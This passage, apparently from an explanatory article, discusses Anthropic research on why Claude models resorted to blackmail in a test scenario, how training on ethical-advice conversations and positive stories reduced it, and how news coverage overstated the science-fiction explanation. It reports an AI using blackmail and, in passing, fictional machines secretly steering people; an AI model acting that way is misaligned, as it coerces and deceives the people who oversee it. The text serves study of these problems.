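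Kutasov and colleagues also found a more efficient remedy than stories by training Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and brought the rate of bad behaviour close to zero. Models can evidently learn good conduct from explanations as well as stories.

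The company measured all these figures, though on its own models. It believes, but has not shown, that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, but they don't report testing whether a model trained without it would still resort to blackmail. Some indirect evidence comes from a related test, in which Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it were continuing a story about some other machine. The success of the positive stories also fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

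Anthropic also attributes much of the behaviour to its own training. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety examples were chats that didn't involve the model using software tools by itself. The company thinks that Claude, without relevant examples, fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The headlines left this out. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) says the company "has traced" the behaviour to science fiction, which presents Anthropic's belief as an established finding. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) is more careful in its text, where it reports the cause as Anthropic's opinion. In the statement it quotes, the cause is "internet text that portrays AI as evil", a much broader category than novels.

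Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. That is only modestly reassuring. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, released shortly before Haiku 4.5, on situations similar to the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic accepts that its tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour they don't cover.

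### Fewer gloomy stories, or more good ones

The two studies give writers little reason to stop writing gloomy stories. Adding bad examples did little harm in most of Tice and colleagues' tests, and developers can leave a story that worries them out of the training text without asking anyone not to publish it. Warning people matters more than shielding models from the warnings. Reagan might not have asked Vessey his question if *WarGames* had been about something more cheerful.

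The case for more good stories is stronger, but novelists don't have to write them, because language models can easily do so. Models wrote both the approximately 5.5 billion tokens of good examples that Tice and colleagues added to one model's training data and Anthropic's 12,000 stories. At about 130,000 tokens per 100,000-word novel, the first collection is as long as some 42,000 novels and the second is as long as about 230.

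Developers would still need to decide what counts as a good story, since a happy ending isn't enough. The Machines in Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* bring peace and plenty by secretly steering people. A model that copied them would do badly on Tice and colleagues' questions about deception and power. Many of the good examples in that study show an AI that considers doing something harmful, decides against it and explains why, so a good story can be quite dark. A version of *2001* in which HAL thinks about killing the crew, but instead tells them the truth and lets them disconnect it, would probably make better training text than a cheerful novel about kind machines that never tell anyone what they are doing.
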